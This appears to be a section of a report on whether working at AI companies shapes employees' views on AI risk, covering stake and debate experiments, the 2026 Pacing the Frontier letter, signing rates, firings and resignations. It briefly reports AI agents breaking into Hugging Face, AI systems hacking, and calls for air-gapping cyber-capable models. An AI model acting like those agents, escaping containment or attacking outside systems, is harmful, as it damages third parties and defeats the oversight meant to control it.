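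The closest parallel to shares in an employer is *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019), which recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the March 2015 election. Most received $50 or $100 in shares or index funds, or vouchers to buy them, and 309 served as a control group. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies and indices, though a handful of people received indices from other countries. For up to seven weeks, the investors could buy or sell a tenth of their holdings each week, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers asked political questions in separate surveys, and only one participant mentioned the election when asked what the study was about.

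In the control group, 24.8% voted for parties that favoured restarting peace talks, against 30.9% of those who received assets. Parties sceptical of talks got 35.8% of the control group's votes and 31.2% of the asset group's. The study oversampled centrist voters, who change their minds more readily, but the shift was still 4 to 5 points after the researchers adjusted for this. They questioned 943 of the participants again a year later and found a difference of about the same size in voting intentions.

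Jha and Shayo tested whether the investors had voted to raise the value of their portfolios, since peace talks tend to raise share prices in both economies. They made a third of the investors sell everything the weekend before the election, and those investors' votes shifted at least as much as the others' did. Doubling the stake from $50 to $100 made little difference. The investors also expected a peace deal to bring greater benefits to Israel's economy, but not to themselves personally. They read more financial news and knew more about how the stock market had performed. Greater attention to the economy and higher expectations of what peace would do for it explain about 30% of the change in attitudes to peace.

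The shares therefore seem to have changed people's views by changing what they thought about. This complicates the comparison with company shares in two ways. An AI researcher who sells or gives away their shares may keep the outlook they acquired while holding them, so giving up the shares may not make them neutral. The change was also not clearly a bias, because investors who follow the economy may come to understand the costs of conflict better, whereas being assigned a side in a debate teaches the debater nothing about the motion.

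VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views* describes a follow-up in England that supports this account in some respects. Margalit and Shayo sampled 2,700 adults and gave 1,560 of them £50 to invest over six weeks. People who traded real shares moved to the right on questions such as inequality and the role of luck in success, by 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points. Much of the shift in values remained a year later, and it had little to do with whether investors gained or lost money. Play money had no detectable effect, and neither did real money tied to the results of American baseball teams, so the effect seems to depend on combining real money with real companies.

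Holding shares moved Israelis to the left on peace and the English to the right on economics. By analogy, shares in an AI company might make employees more attentive to what AI could do for the economy, or to the damage a disaster would do to the industry. The experiments give no reason to assume that owning shares would always make employees favour fewer rules. Jha and Shayo also warn that larger stakes could act directly on people's self-interest. An employee whose savings depend on one firm has far more than $100 at stake, and the policies they are asked about could raise or lower the firm's value.

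### Declaring an interest

The usual remedy for a suspected conflict of interest is disclosure, as in Mary Phuong's warning to viewers about her employer. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure helps. Participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Participants earned money for accuracy, but some advisers benefited from high estimates. Participants who were told about this conflict did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because advisers felt freer to mislead people who had been warned and exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined these two motives separately, calling them moral licensing and strategic exaggeration.

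In his doctoral dissertation on the same work, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain gives several reasons why listeners adjust too little. Most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, so they see no need to discount advice from someone who seems honest, though the bias is more often unintentional. Patients readily agree that gifts from drug companies affect doctors in general, but few can imagine that the gifts affect their own doctor. Admitting to an interest can even make an adviser seem more honest. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one demonstration, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, said whether Attila the Hun was defeated before or after that year, and then guessed the actual year. People with higher phone numbers tended to guess later years.

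A p(doom) figure could have the same effect. In the earlier invented example, a listener who heard a company's expert say that alignment is not very hard should have lowered their estimate only from 50% to 40%. The coin-jar results suggest that real listeners would lower it further, and that the same error would make them raise it too far after hearing an alarming figure from someone whose job depends on alarm.

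Outside the laboratory, Cain describes the stock analysts of the 1990s, whose banks wanted business from the companies they rated. At the start of the decade, the analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell", and by the end about 50. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying. This evidence is not experimental, and optimistic analysts may have been more likely to get jobs in a boom. But the bias persisted even though analysts' predictions could soon be checked against market prices, a check that predictions about superintelligence lack.

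Other researchers have found better results for disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms limit the harm in some experiments, but reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has an interest too, since he is defending his own earlier findings. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to consider. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI safety researchers have reputations among their peers, but a legislator who hears an expert once and cannot check the forecast for years is in a position closer to that of the participants in the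 original experiment.

### How well the results fit AI safety

The following table sets out the four experiments that bear most directly on AI company staff and campaigners.

| Experiment | What chance decided | Time with the role or stake | Effect | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | Plaintiff or defendant, and when people learned it | One session | Gap in fair settlement about $26,000 wider | Same session |
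| Schwardmann and colleagues | Side of a debate | Under two hours | 7 points on facts, 6 on confidence | Next day |
| Jha and Shayo | $50 or $100 in assets | Up to seven weeks | 4–6 points more votes for pro-peace parties | One year |
| Margalit and Shayo, in VoxEU | £50 to invest | Six weeks | 11–14% of the Labour–Conservative gap | One year |

A career lasts much longer than these experiments. The debating study gives some reason to think that a job's effect could grow over time, or at least not fade. Differences between left-wing and right-wing debaters shrank over the course of a debate, while differences between the assigned sides did not. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that a disagreement lasts if people keep having to argue for it. Spokespeople for AI companies and for ControlAI have to do so every week, whereas debaters get a new topic and a new side in each round. On the other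 hand, a $100 stake had little more effect than a $50 stake, so a larger stake or a longer time in a role may not bring a proportionate change.

The participants also had less settled opinions than most people who work on AI safety. Several results suggest that firm views and experience make people somewhat less susceptible to these effects. Experienced debaters were less biased about facts, and Israelis who had not traded shares in the six months before the study tended to change more than those who had. But holding shares changed attitudes to peace as much among religious and ultra-Orthodox Israelis as among secular voters, though it had no clear effect on the religious groups' votes, which went overwhelmingly to religious parties. If the same happens in AI safety, an employee's beliefs could shift while their public stance stayed as their friends and colleagues expected, and an analyst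 who looked only at stances would miss the change.

People who disagree with an employer may not be the most resistant to its influence. In the English experiment, left-wing participants, who had further to move, shifted right more than others did. Someone like Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic more worried than he thought his colleagues were, may have more room to change than a recruit who already shared their views.

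In Bensinger's 2021 survey, the average risk estimates of staff at MIRI and staff at OpenAI were about 59 points apart. The debaters' roles produced a gap of 7 points on factual questions. If a job had an effect of only that size, something else, most likely selection, would account for the remaining 52 points. Years of work might well shift beliefs more than the debaters' 15 minutes of preparation did, but the effect would need to be about eight times as large to explain the whole gap.

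The debating study asked debaters and judges the same factual questions. Compared with the judges, who had no side to defend, debaters for and against the motion had shifted by about the same amount. Campaigners sometimes cite motivated reasoning as if only company staff were prone to it, but this result gives no support to the idea that arguing for caution protects people from bias. Having a side was enough to shift the debaters, and a campaigner with no shares and a small salary has one too. The experiment does not show whether alignment is hard.

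## Open letters signed by AI company staff

Survey respondents usually answer in private, but most people who sign an open letter use their own names, with their employer's name beside them. The letters therefore show what employees are willing to say in public. A signature is stronger evidence of belief when the signer risked more by signing.

### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

The largest letter from AI company staff appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Pacing the Frontier (2026) argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Its only request is that the American government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing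 automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Guidelight and Encode, which The Stanford Review included in the network it alleged, supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026).

The wording made the letter easy to sign. The blogger thezvi, an enthusiastic supporter of the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it separates preparing to intervene from intervening, avoids words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and does not spell out the danger of extinction. People could therefore sign it even if they doubted that it was time to slow down or that alignment is hard. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had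 talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the term "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI employee. The term also suited her employer. Free Press Journal reported in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman wrote in September that by "pacing" OpenAI did not mean "stopping".

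Seventy signatories had added public comments by the end of the first day, and their views differed widely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dylan Moore, who works in robotics, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal".

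Few of the comments directly address how hard alignment is, but two from Google do. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team working on ways to oversee AI systems, called oversight a tractable problem that needs more time. Xerxes Dotiwalla wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Hubinger and Carlsmith of Anthropic also signed, although Carlsmith has called for global restraint and Hubinger mainly for research. The letter's request is so mild that signing it does not show how hard someone thinks alignment is.

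### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) archives the list as it stood on launch day, with 1,134 signatories. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 (24%) were anonymous. The table below gives the count for the four main employers. Andrew Trask calculated the signing rates, reproduced by thezvi, from slightly later signature counts and staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Anonymous | Signing rate | Company's response |
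|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 128 (24%) | 9.8% of 5,567 | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 58 (18%) | 3.3% of 10,473 | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 67 (35%) | 1.9% of 10,219, a doubtful base | No immediate response |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 11 (18%) | No suitable base | Declined to comment |

The Google rate is unreliable because its base appears to be the staff of Google DeepMind, while the signatories come from all over Google, including a security officer in its cloud business. Dividing by Google's entire workforce would be worse, since most of those people have nothing to do with frontier models and the rate would fall to about 0.1%. The same goes for Meta. Wang later guessed that 8–10% of all frontier company employees had signed. The list had 1,386 names by then, which is about 5% of Trask's combined total for the other three companies.

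The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable, and Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. Anonymity does not explain the gap, since counting only named people on the launch-day list still gives rates of about 7.3% for Anthropic and 2.6% for OpenAI.

Job titles give limited information about who signed. By a hand count, the archived list includes about 35 named people whose titles mention safety or alignment, and nine with sales titles. If the companies employed equal numbers of each, safety staff would have signed at about four times the rate of sales staff. If they employed five salespeople for every safety researcher, the ratio would be nearly twenty. Both ratios are too low, because many safety researchers, including Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, did not list a team.

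Engineers are even harder to identify, since "member of technical staff" covers almost everyone who writes code or runs experiments. Nicholas Joseph signed with that title, and we know that he leads pre-training at Anthropic only from his comment. He thought it prudent to be able to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. People who make models more capable would lose more from a slowdown than most of their colleagues, so Clyde's comment is better evidence of his beliefs than his signature is.

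### What a signature cost

Anthropic employees who signed the letter were agreeing with their management. Axios reported that in June the company became the first leading developer to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed the letter. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed too, and Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter on the day it came out.

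The threefold gap between the two companies therefore has several possible explanations. Worried people may prefer to work at Anthropic (selection), Anthropic may make its staff more worried (influence), or staff may have followed a chief executive who had already signed. There is some direct evidence of selection. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Leike and William Saunders both resigned from OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024, and both are on the 2026 list as Anthropic employees. But two people barely change a count of 533. The mix of jobs could also matter, though if only researchers signed, and at the same rate in both companies, researchers would have to make up three times as large a share of Anthropic's staff as of OpenAI's to explain the gap.

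The timing is slight evidence that staff were not merely obeying their employers. The letter had more than 1,000 names when it was published, so most people had probably signed before either company publicly endorsed it. At OpenAI, 330 of the final 394 signatories were on the launch-day list. But they may well have already known that their leaders approved.

Meta's staff had less encouragement to sign. On the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Only 18% of Meta's signatories withheld their names, the same share as at OpenAI, while 35% did at Google, which suggests that anonymity is a poor measure of fear. But the Meta figure rests on 62 people, and those who were most afraid may not have signed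 at all. At Anthropic, a quarter withheld their names even though their chief executive had signed, so some of them must have had reasons other than fear of the boss, such as a dislike of publicity.

Nobody from xAI is on the list. Fortune (2022) reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, dismissed the organisers of an open letter criticising Elon Musk's behaviour on Twitter. xAI staff may have kept quiet because they remembered this, which would be a case of an employer constraining advocacy. It is equally possible that few people with these worries choose to work at xAI, or that the AI letter's organisers had no contacts there.

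Critics had another reason to think executives' signatures meant little. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. An executive who fears that rivals would overtake a company that stopped alone can consistently give that as an answer, and the letter includes this argument. But asking a government for tools to use later commits the executive to nothing in the meantime. An engineer cannot stop the company, and signing may be one of the strongest public acts available short of resigning, which Jacob Coxon did six weeks after he signed.

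### Letters that asked for more

Employer approval can produce very high signing rates. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Because so many people signed, a signature is evidence of almost nothing about any one of them. Refusing was unusual, and according to Transformer, four employees known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed: Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left by the following May, and OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak.

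Kokotajlo then helped organise the Right to Warn letter of June 2024. Its 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff, asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not punish people who go public when those channels fail. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Their anonymity is better evidence that employers constrain staff than the anonymous names on the 2026 list, because the letter criticised how their own employer treated critics.

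But the group disclosed little. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, since Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. The signatories may have been constrained from sharing confidential information, or they may have had nothing worse to report.

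In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, while Anthropic had said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill. A current OpenAI employee who signed was publicly contradicting the company about a law that would soon have bound it, which makes that signature stronger evidence of belief than one on Pacing the Frontier. Some signatories were former employees, however, who risked less.

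The contrast in numbers fits the view that employees speak up more when they risk less by doing so. It would also fit employees simply becoming more worried between 2024 and 2026, after two years of rapid progress and the attack on Hugging Face. A call for international "red lines" in September 2025 falls between the two. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but their chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The call did not specify the limits, so vague wording probably helped to attract signatures here too.

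A letter from February 2026 comes closer to holding the date constant. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI on a request that both companies refuse Pentagon terms that could allow mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own military deal the same day. Five months later, 330 OpenAI staff signed Pacing the Frontier on launch day, more than three times as many as had signed the February letter, while Google's count fell to 191.

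OpenAI's rise fits the idea that staff sign more readily when their company agrees with them. Google's numbers fit this less well, since far more of its staff signed a demand on their own employer than signed a letter that Google had not opposed. Perhaps Google's workforce, most of which does not build frontier models, cares more about weapons and surveillance. WrittenlyHub is a minor site, and the organisers of the two letters may have reached different people, so the comparison deserves modest weight.

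### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a letter about AI models capable of cyberattacks. They asked organisations that develop or test such models to adopt strong containment immediately, starting with "air gapping", or cutting the models off from outside networks. They also wanted an international body to set standards for giving the models more access, and compulsory reporting of containment failures, with the reports eventually made public, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The leading companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House a month earlier, but the signatories argued that such commitments were not enough, CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported.

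Someone who thinks people's jobs shape their stances can point out that the three best-known signatories do not work for AI companies and asked for something expensive now, whereas company staff asked a government for something useful later. Beliefs about how hard alignment is don't obviously explain the difference. A person who thinks alignment is easy could still want an untested hacking model kept off the internet, and a person who thinks it is nearly impossible might see air gaps as a distraction.

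The two letters differ in their requests and timing as well as their severity. The scientists did not ask for slower development, and a company could keep training more capable models behind an air gap. There was also more to react to by October, because Anthropic, Meta and Google had all reported hacking by their own AI systems since the July letter. Many company staff might have signed the scientists' letter if asked, and the scientists might have signed the staff letter.

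Yann LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk. That belief fits his long-standing scepticism, but it doesn't explain why he would reject the letter, since containment standards are a remedy for engineering failures.

### What staff think their employers would punish

Open letters don't show what people decided against saying. A 2025 forum debate comes closer to showing this. It began with *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, in which Bagiński and Buteau argued that people who join AI companies to reduce the danger, and who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, should say so publicly.

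Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind declined to call publicly for a ban, citing both his beliefs about alignment and his position at the company. He thought a ban was politically infeasible and would probably be badly implemented, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every plan based on current methods was bound to fail. He also expected that a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company. He asked readers to remember, before concluding that he was corrupt, that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis".

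Nanda did not expect anyone to lose their job for expressing such a belief, but he thought a researcher who did so on a podcast would probably stop getting permission to speak to the media. He could imagine a company firing someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to express inflammatory opinions. Communications departments often demand the right to edit an interview, and hosts tend to agree because they want other guests from the same company.

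Researchers can say alarming things if they choose dull words, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping its data centre. Nanda worried more that senior managers might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He advised the public to assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He works under these constraints himself and defends them as normal professional behaviour.

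Nate Soares of MIRI replied that a company that withdrew permission over such a remark would be using its alignment research to falsely reassure the public. He suggested that researchers mention their support for a stop as a friendly aside and, if the company objected, press it to justify its rule. Nanda answered that large companies are not that coherent. He said the job of the people who approve interviews is to protect the company's image, and their decisions reveal little about whether its engineers or executives will adopt safer methods.

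Other participants' experience varied by employer. Someone working on capabilities at Anthropic favoured a worldwide moratorium lasting decades, with about 70% confidence, and regularly said so at work without serious social consequences, but did not expect the same elsewhere. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly while at OpenAI. Even during a period when they hardly minded whether they stayed, they were scared of angering people enough to be fired. Such fear could restrain staff even where no manager had threatened anyone.

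Some participants had reasons unrelated to their employer for not backing a ban. One had signed letters supporting red lines, an AI treaty and SB 1047, but suspected that a pause would do more good later, when evidence of misalignment would be firmer and AI systems could help with the research. An OpenAI employee thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades was tiny. This employee opposed a pause but would happily support a ban on dangerous superintelligence.

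Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote a short statement saying that it was bad to race towards superintelligence before knowing how to stop it killing everyone, and that he wished the world could coordinate to avoid this. Readers applauded, but Nanda objected that the statement was far weaker than what the post had asked for, since even an opponent of any government ban could agree with it. He also said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, publicly asked the world to shut down every AI company, including their own. By the following July, 1,134 people had signed the much milder Pacing the Frontier, including Gao and Nanda. That is consistent with Nanda's prediction, and the difference between the two numbers gives some idea of how much the wording matters.

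A harder case for Nanda's confidence about firings came in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had signed Pacing the Frontier, but so had nearly 400 of their colleagues, so their signatures can't have singled them out. They had gone further than most signatories. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

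OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The researchers deny wrongdoing, and outsiders cannot check either account. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he called the stated reason a pretext (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

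Their former colleagues may not be able to check either, and the three wrote that staff were now afraid to speak. If current employees stay silent about the case, the reason could be fear, legal caution or a belief that the company was right. Another staff letter would be better evidence. If OpenAI's signing rate fell on a request as mild as July's while Anthropic's held steady, fear or the departure of worried staff would be more likely explanations than a sudden loss of concern about alignment.

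## Who joins AI companies, who leaves, and what they say afterwards

A signature records what someone was willing to say on one day. Following the same person for years can show whether they were worried before they took a job, and whether the worry grew, faded or simply became public. Hardly anyone has done this systematically, so most of the evidence comes from individual careers. For each, it helps to ask whether the belief, the job or the public statement changed first, and what was happening in AI at the time.

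### Who joins

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading developers, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. If worry about safety drove the founders to leave, they still built another company that trains frontier models. Their move fits the idea that people who worry more about safety tend to end up at Anthropic rather than OpenAI, which would help explain why Anthropic's staff signed Pacing the Frontier at three times the rate of OpenAI's.

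*AI Watch*, Rice's database of people and organisations connected with AI safety, lists nine people who have held posts at both companies. The true number is higher, since the database omits Chris Olah's job at Anthropic and has not been updated since June 2024. It cannot show how many people left, because 6,172 of its 9,061 positions have no end date, either because the person still holds the post or because nobody has entered the date.

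The database is more useful for showing what some people did before they joined a company. Rice lists positions at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for Jan Leike, and at AI Impacts and the Effective Altruism Foundation for Daniel Kokotajlo. Few people took an interest in those organisations unless they already thought AI might be dangerous. Both men later worked at OpenAI, so people who worry about AI do not always avoid AI companies, unlike those in World A, the invented world where employers change nobody's mind.

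Other recruits came through friendships and mathematical talent. Three of the six members of Jacob Coxon's British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad went on to work for AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. After university Coxon lived at Newspeak House, a shared residence in London for people interested in technology and politics. Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's work on testing models for threats to national security, was a guest at its parties. A social circle like this could influence both a person's views and where they work, without either one causing the other.

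Safety-minded people have also had conflicting advice about jobs at AI companies. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that even safety researchers do harm by working at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, because their methods help make products more useful, managers can move them to commercial work, and their presence helps the company look responsible. He also thought long hours among people on the same pay were bad for a researcher's judgement. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that the charity listed such jobs because, for some readers, they could be the best career step, even outside safety. Ellen answered that readers could go straight from the listing to the application without seeing the charity's warnings.

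Another participant defended taking such jobs, arguing that people in an organisation tend to converge on the same beliefs. If a worried person turns down a job, someone less worried will take it, and the whole company will gradually become more complacent. This participant also expected colleagues and the public to listen more to a worried engineer than to a safety specialist, because worrying is part of the specialist's job.

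In a separate discussion, a former whistle-blower from another industry predicted the reverse, that more recruits would become converts than whistle-blowers, because people adjust their attitudes to fit their daily work. Someone replied that several OpenAI employees had already spoken out, and that one whistle-blower might do more good than several converts did harm. Neither side had counted the converts. The dispute still shows how two people who agree about how hard alignment is can make opposite choices about working at an AI company, if one thinks insiders can steer the company and the other doesn't.

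### Shares and the 2024 departures from OpenAI

AI companies pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them by staying for a set time. In the discussion about converts, one participant wrote that some safety-minded employees held shares worth several million or tens of millions of dollars, and that a few were billionaires on paper. Shares give employees a reason to stay until the next vesting date and to avoid damaging the company's value afterwards.

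Until May 2024, OpenAI also gave departing staff a reason to keep quiet, because its non-disparagement agreements put at risk shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned that spring. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the threat once it became public.

Kokotajlo was already worried about AI when he lost confidence in OpenAI, and he then resigned and criticized the company. Working there does not seem to have reassured him. Leike also left that May, writing publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. Either his opinion of OpenAI had changed or he had become free to express it, but he was still willing to do alignment research at a company racing to build better models.

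The end of OpenAI's agreements offers a rough test of whether they had kept former staff quiet. If they had, criticism should have increased when they lapsed, and the Right to Warn letter, which seven former OpenAI employees signed, did appear within weeks. But the row over the agreements had also drawn journalists' attention and given former staff something new to criticise, so the letter might have appeared at about that time anyway.

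### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's career is the best documented of the recent cases. At school he read *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which helped convince him that rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. OpenAI hired him in 2023 through a six-month residency for people new to AI research, and he specialised in pre-training. A former colleague told Hindustan Times that he was a "normal researcher" with concerns typical of the field. A friend urged him to leave pre-training because it might be dangerous for the world, but he stayed, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

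Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that in February the company removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Coxon left after only four months, so he must have joined around May, after the pledge was gone, and its removal can't be what changed his mind about his employer.

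In July he signed Pacing the Frontier. At the start of September he switched from pre-training to safety research, but a "feeling of impending doom" persisted. On 8 September he resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

His belief that AI could be catastrophic was at least ten years old by then, so it can't explain why he left when he did. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, he described the decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "snapped", and said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made him more worried. He no longer assumed that governments would step in. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as saying that the world did not seem on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving models.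 He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, which he thought the attack had made more achievable. These beliefs are mostly about politics and speed. He also wrote that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require extraordinary confidence that there was no better option, but he left no earlier statement showing whether his view of its difficulty had changed.

His accusations appeared on the day he resigned, which is consistent with his job having kept him quiet. But he rejects the label of whistle-blower and says he only repeated in public what researchers tell one another in private. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, though he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners.

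He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but his accusations could have hurt that company as well. Giving up the money is good evidence that he meant what he said, and it makes it hard to argue that his warning was marketing for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. Critics called his resignation part of a coordinated plot, but Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

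Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, gave his own estimate of above 10%, and stayed at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, interprets this as a disagreement over the argument that a company that stops alone hands the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon no longer found that argument a good enough reason to stay, and Hubinger apparently did. Their jobs could also explain the difference. Hubinger leads research on the problem that frightens him, while Coxon had spent three years helping to make models more capable and one week on safety. Two people are too few to tell which explanation matters more.

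### Other departures in 2026

Joe Benton, who had been on Coxon's Olympiad team, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two weeks later he published his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), where he writes that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more than he had planned. So another person's statement prompted him to speak out, rather than his own freedom from an employer. He thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

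Benton asked for something milder than a halt. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to disclose their progress towards AI that improves itself, report accidents and near-misses, meet minimum standards and let independent assessors check that they do. METR carries out assessments of this kind, so his stance matches his new employer's work as neatly as a company researcher's might match a company's. He may have chosen METR because he already held this view, which would be another case of selection, here among people who leave.

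Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR at about the same time. He had enjoyed his work and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Liu's *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (2026) reports that he had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%. He held this view while he worked for an AI company and kept it when he left, but he had changed his mind about how urgent the problem was and where he could do most about it.

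Two more safety researchers left DeepMind. Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation on 14 September and called on companies to slow down, coordinate and be more open. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reported that he planned to help more people work on catastrophic risks. Alex Turner had left in June, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't have caused his departure. He wrote a blog post questioning whether existing safeguards would be enough, and in September he backed Coxon. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) quoted him as writing that it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone.

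Some people who leave AI companies with a warning make no demands. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February to write and study poetry, saying that the "world is in peril", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

### People who spoke up and stayed

Employers alone don't explain people's stances, since someone's views can shift while they keep the same job. A few hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote: "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast." He added that he was not sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Clark's job had not changed. He also wrote too early to be copying Coxon's announcement, though he may have known Coxon's views privately.

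Others spoke up that week without resigning. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal.

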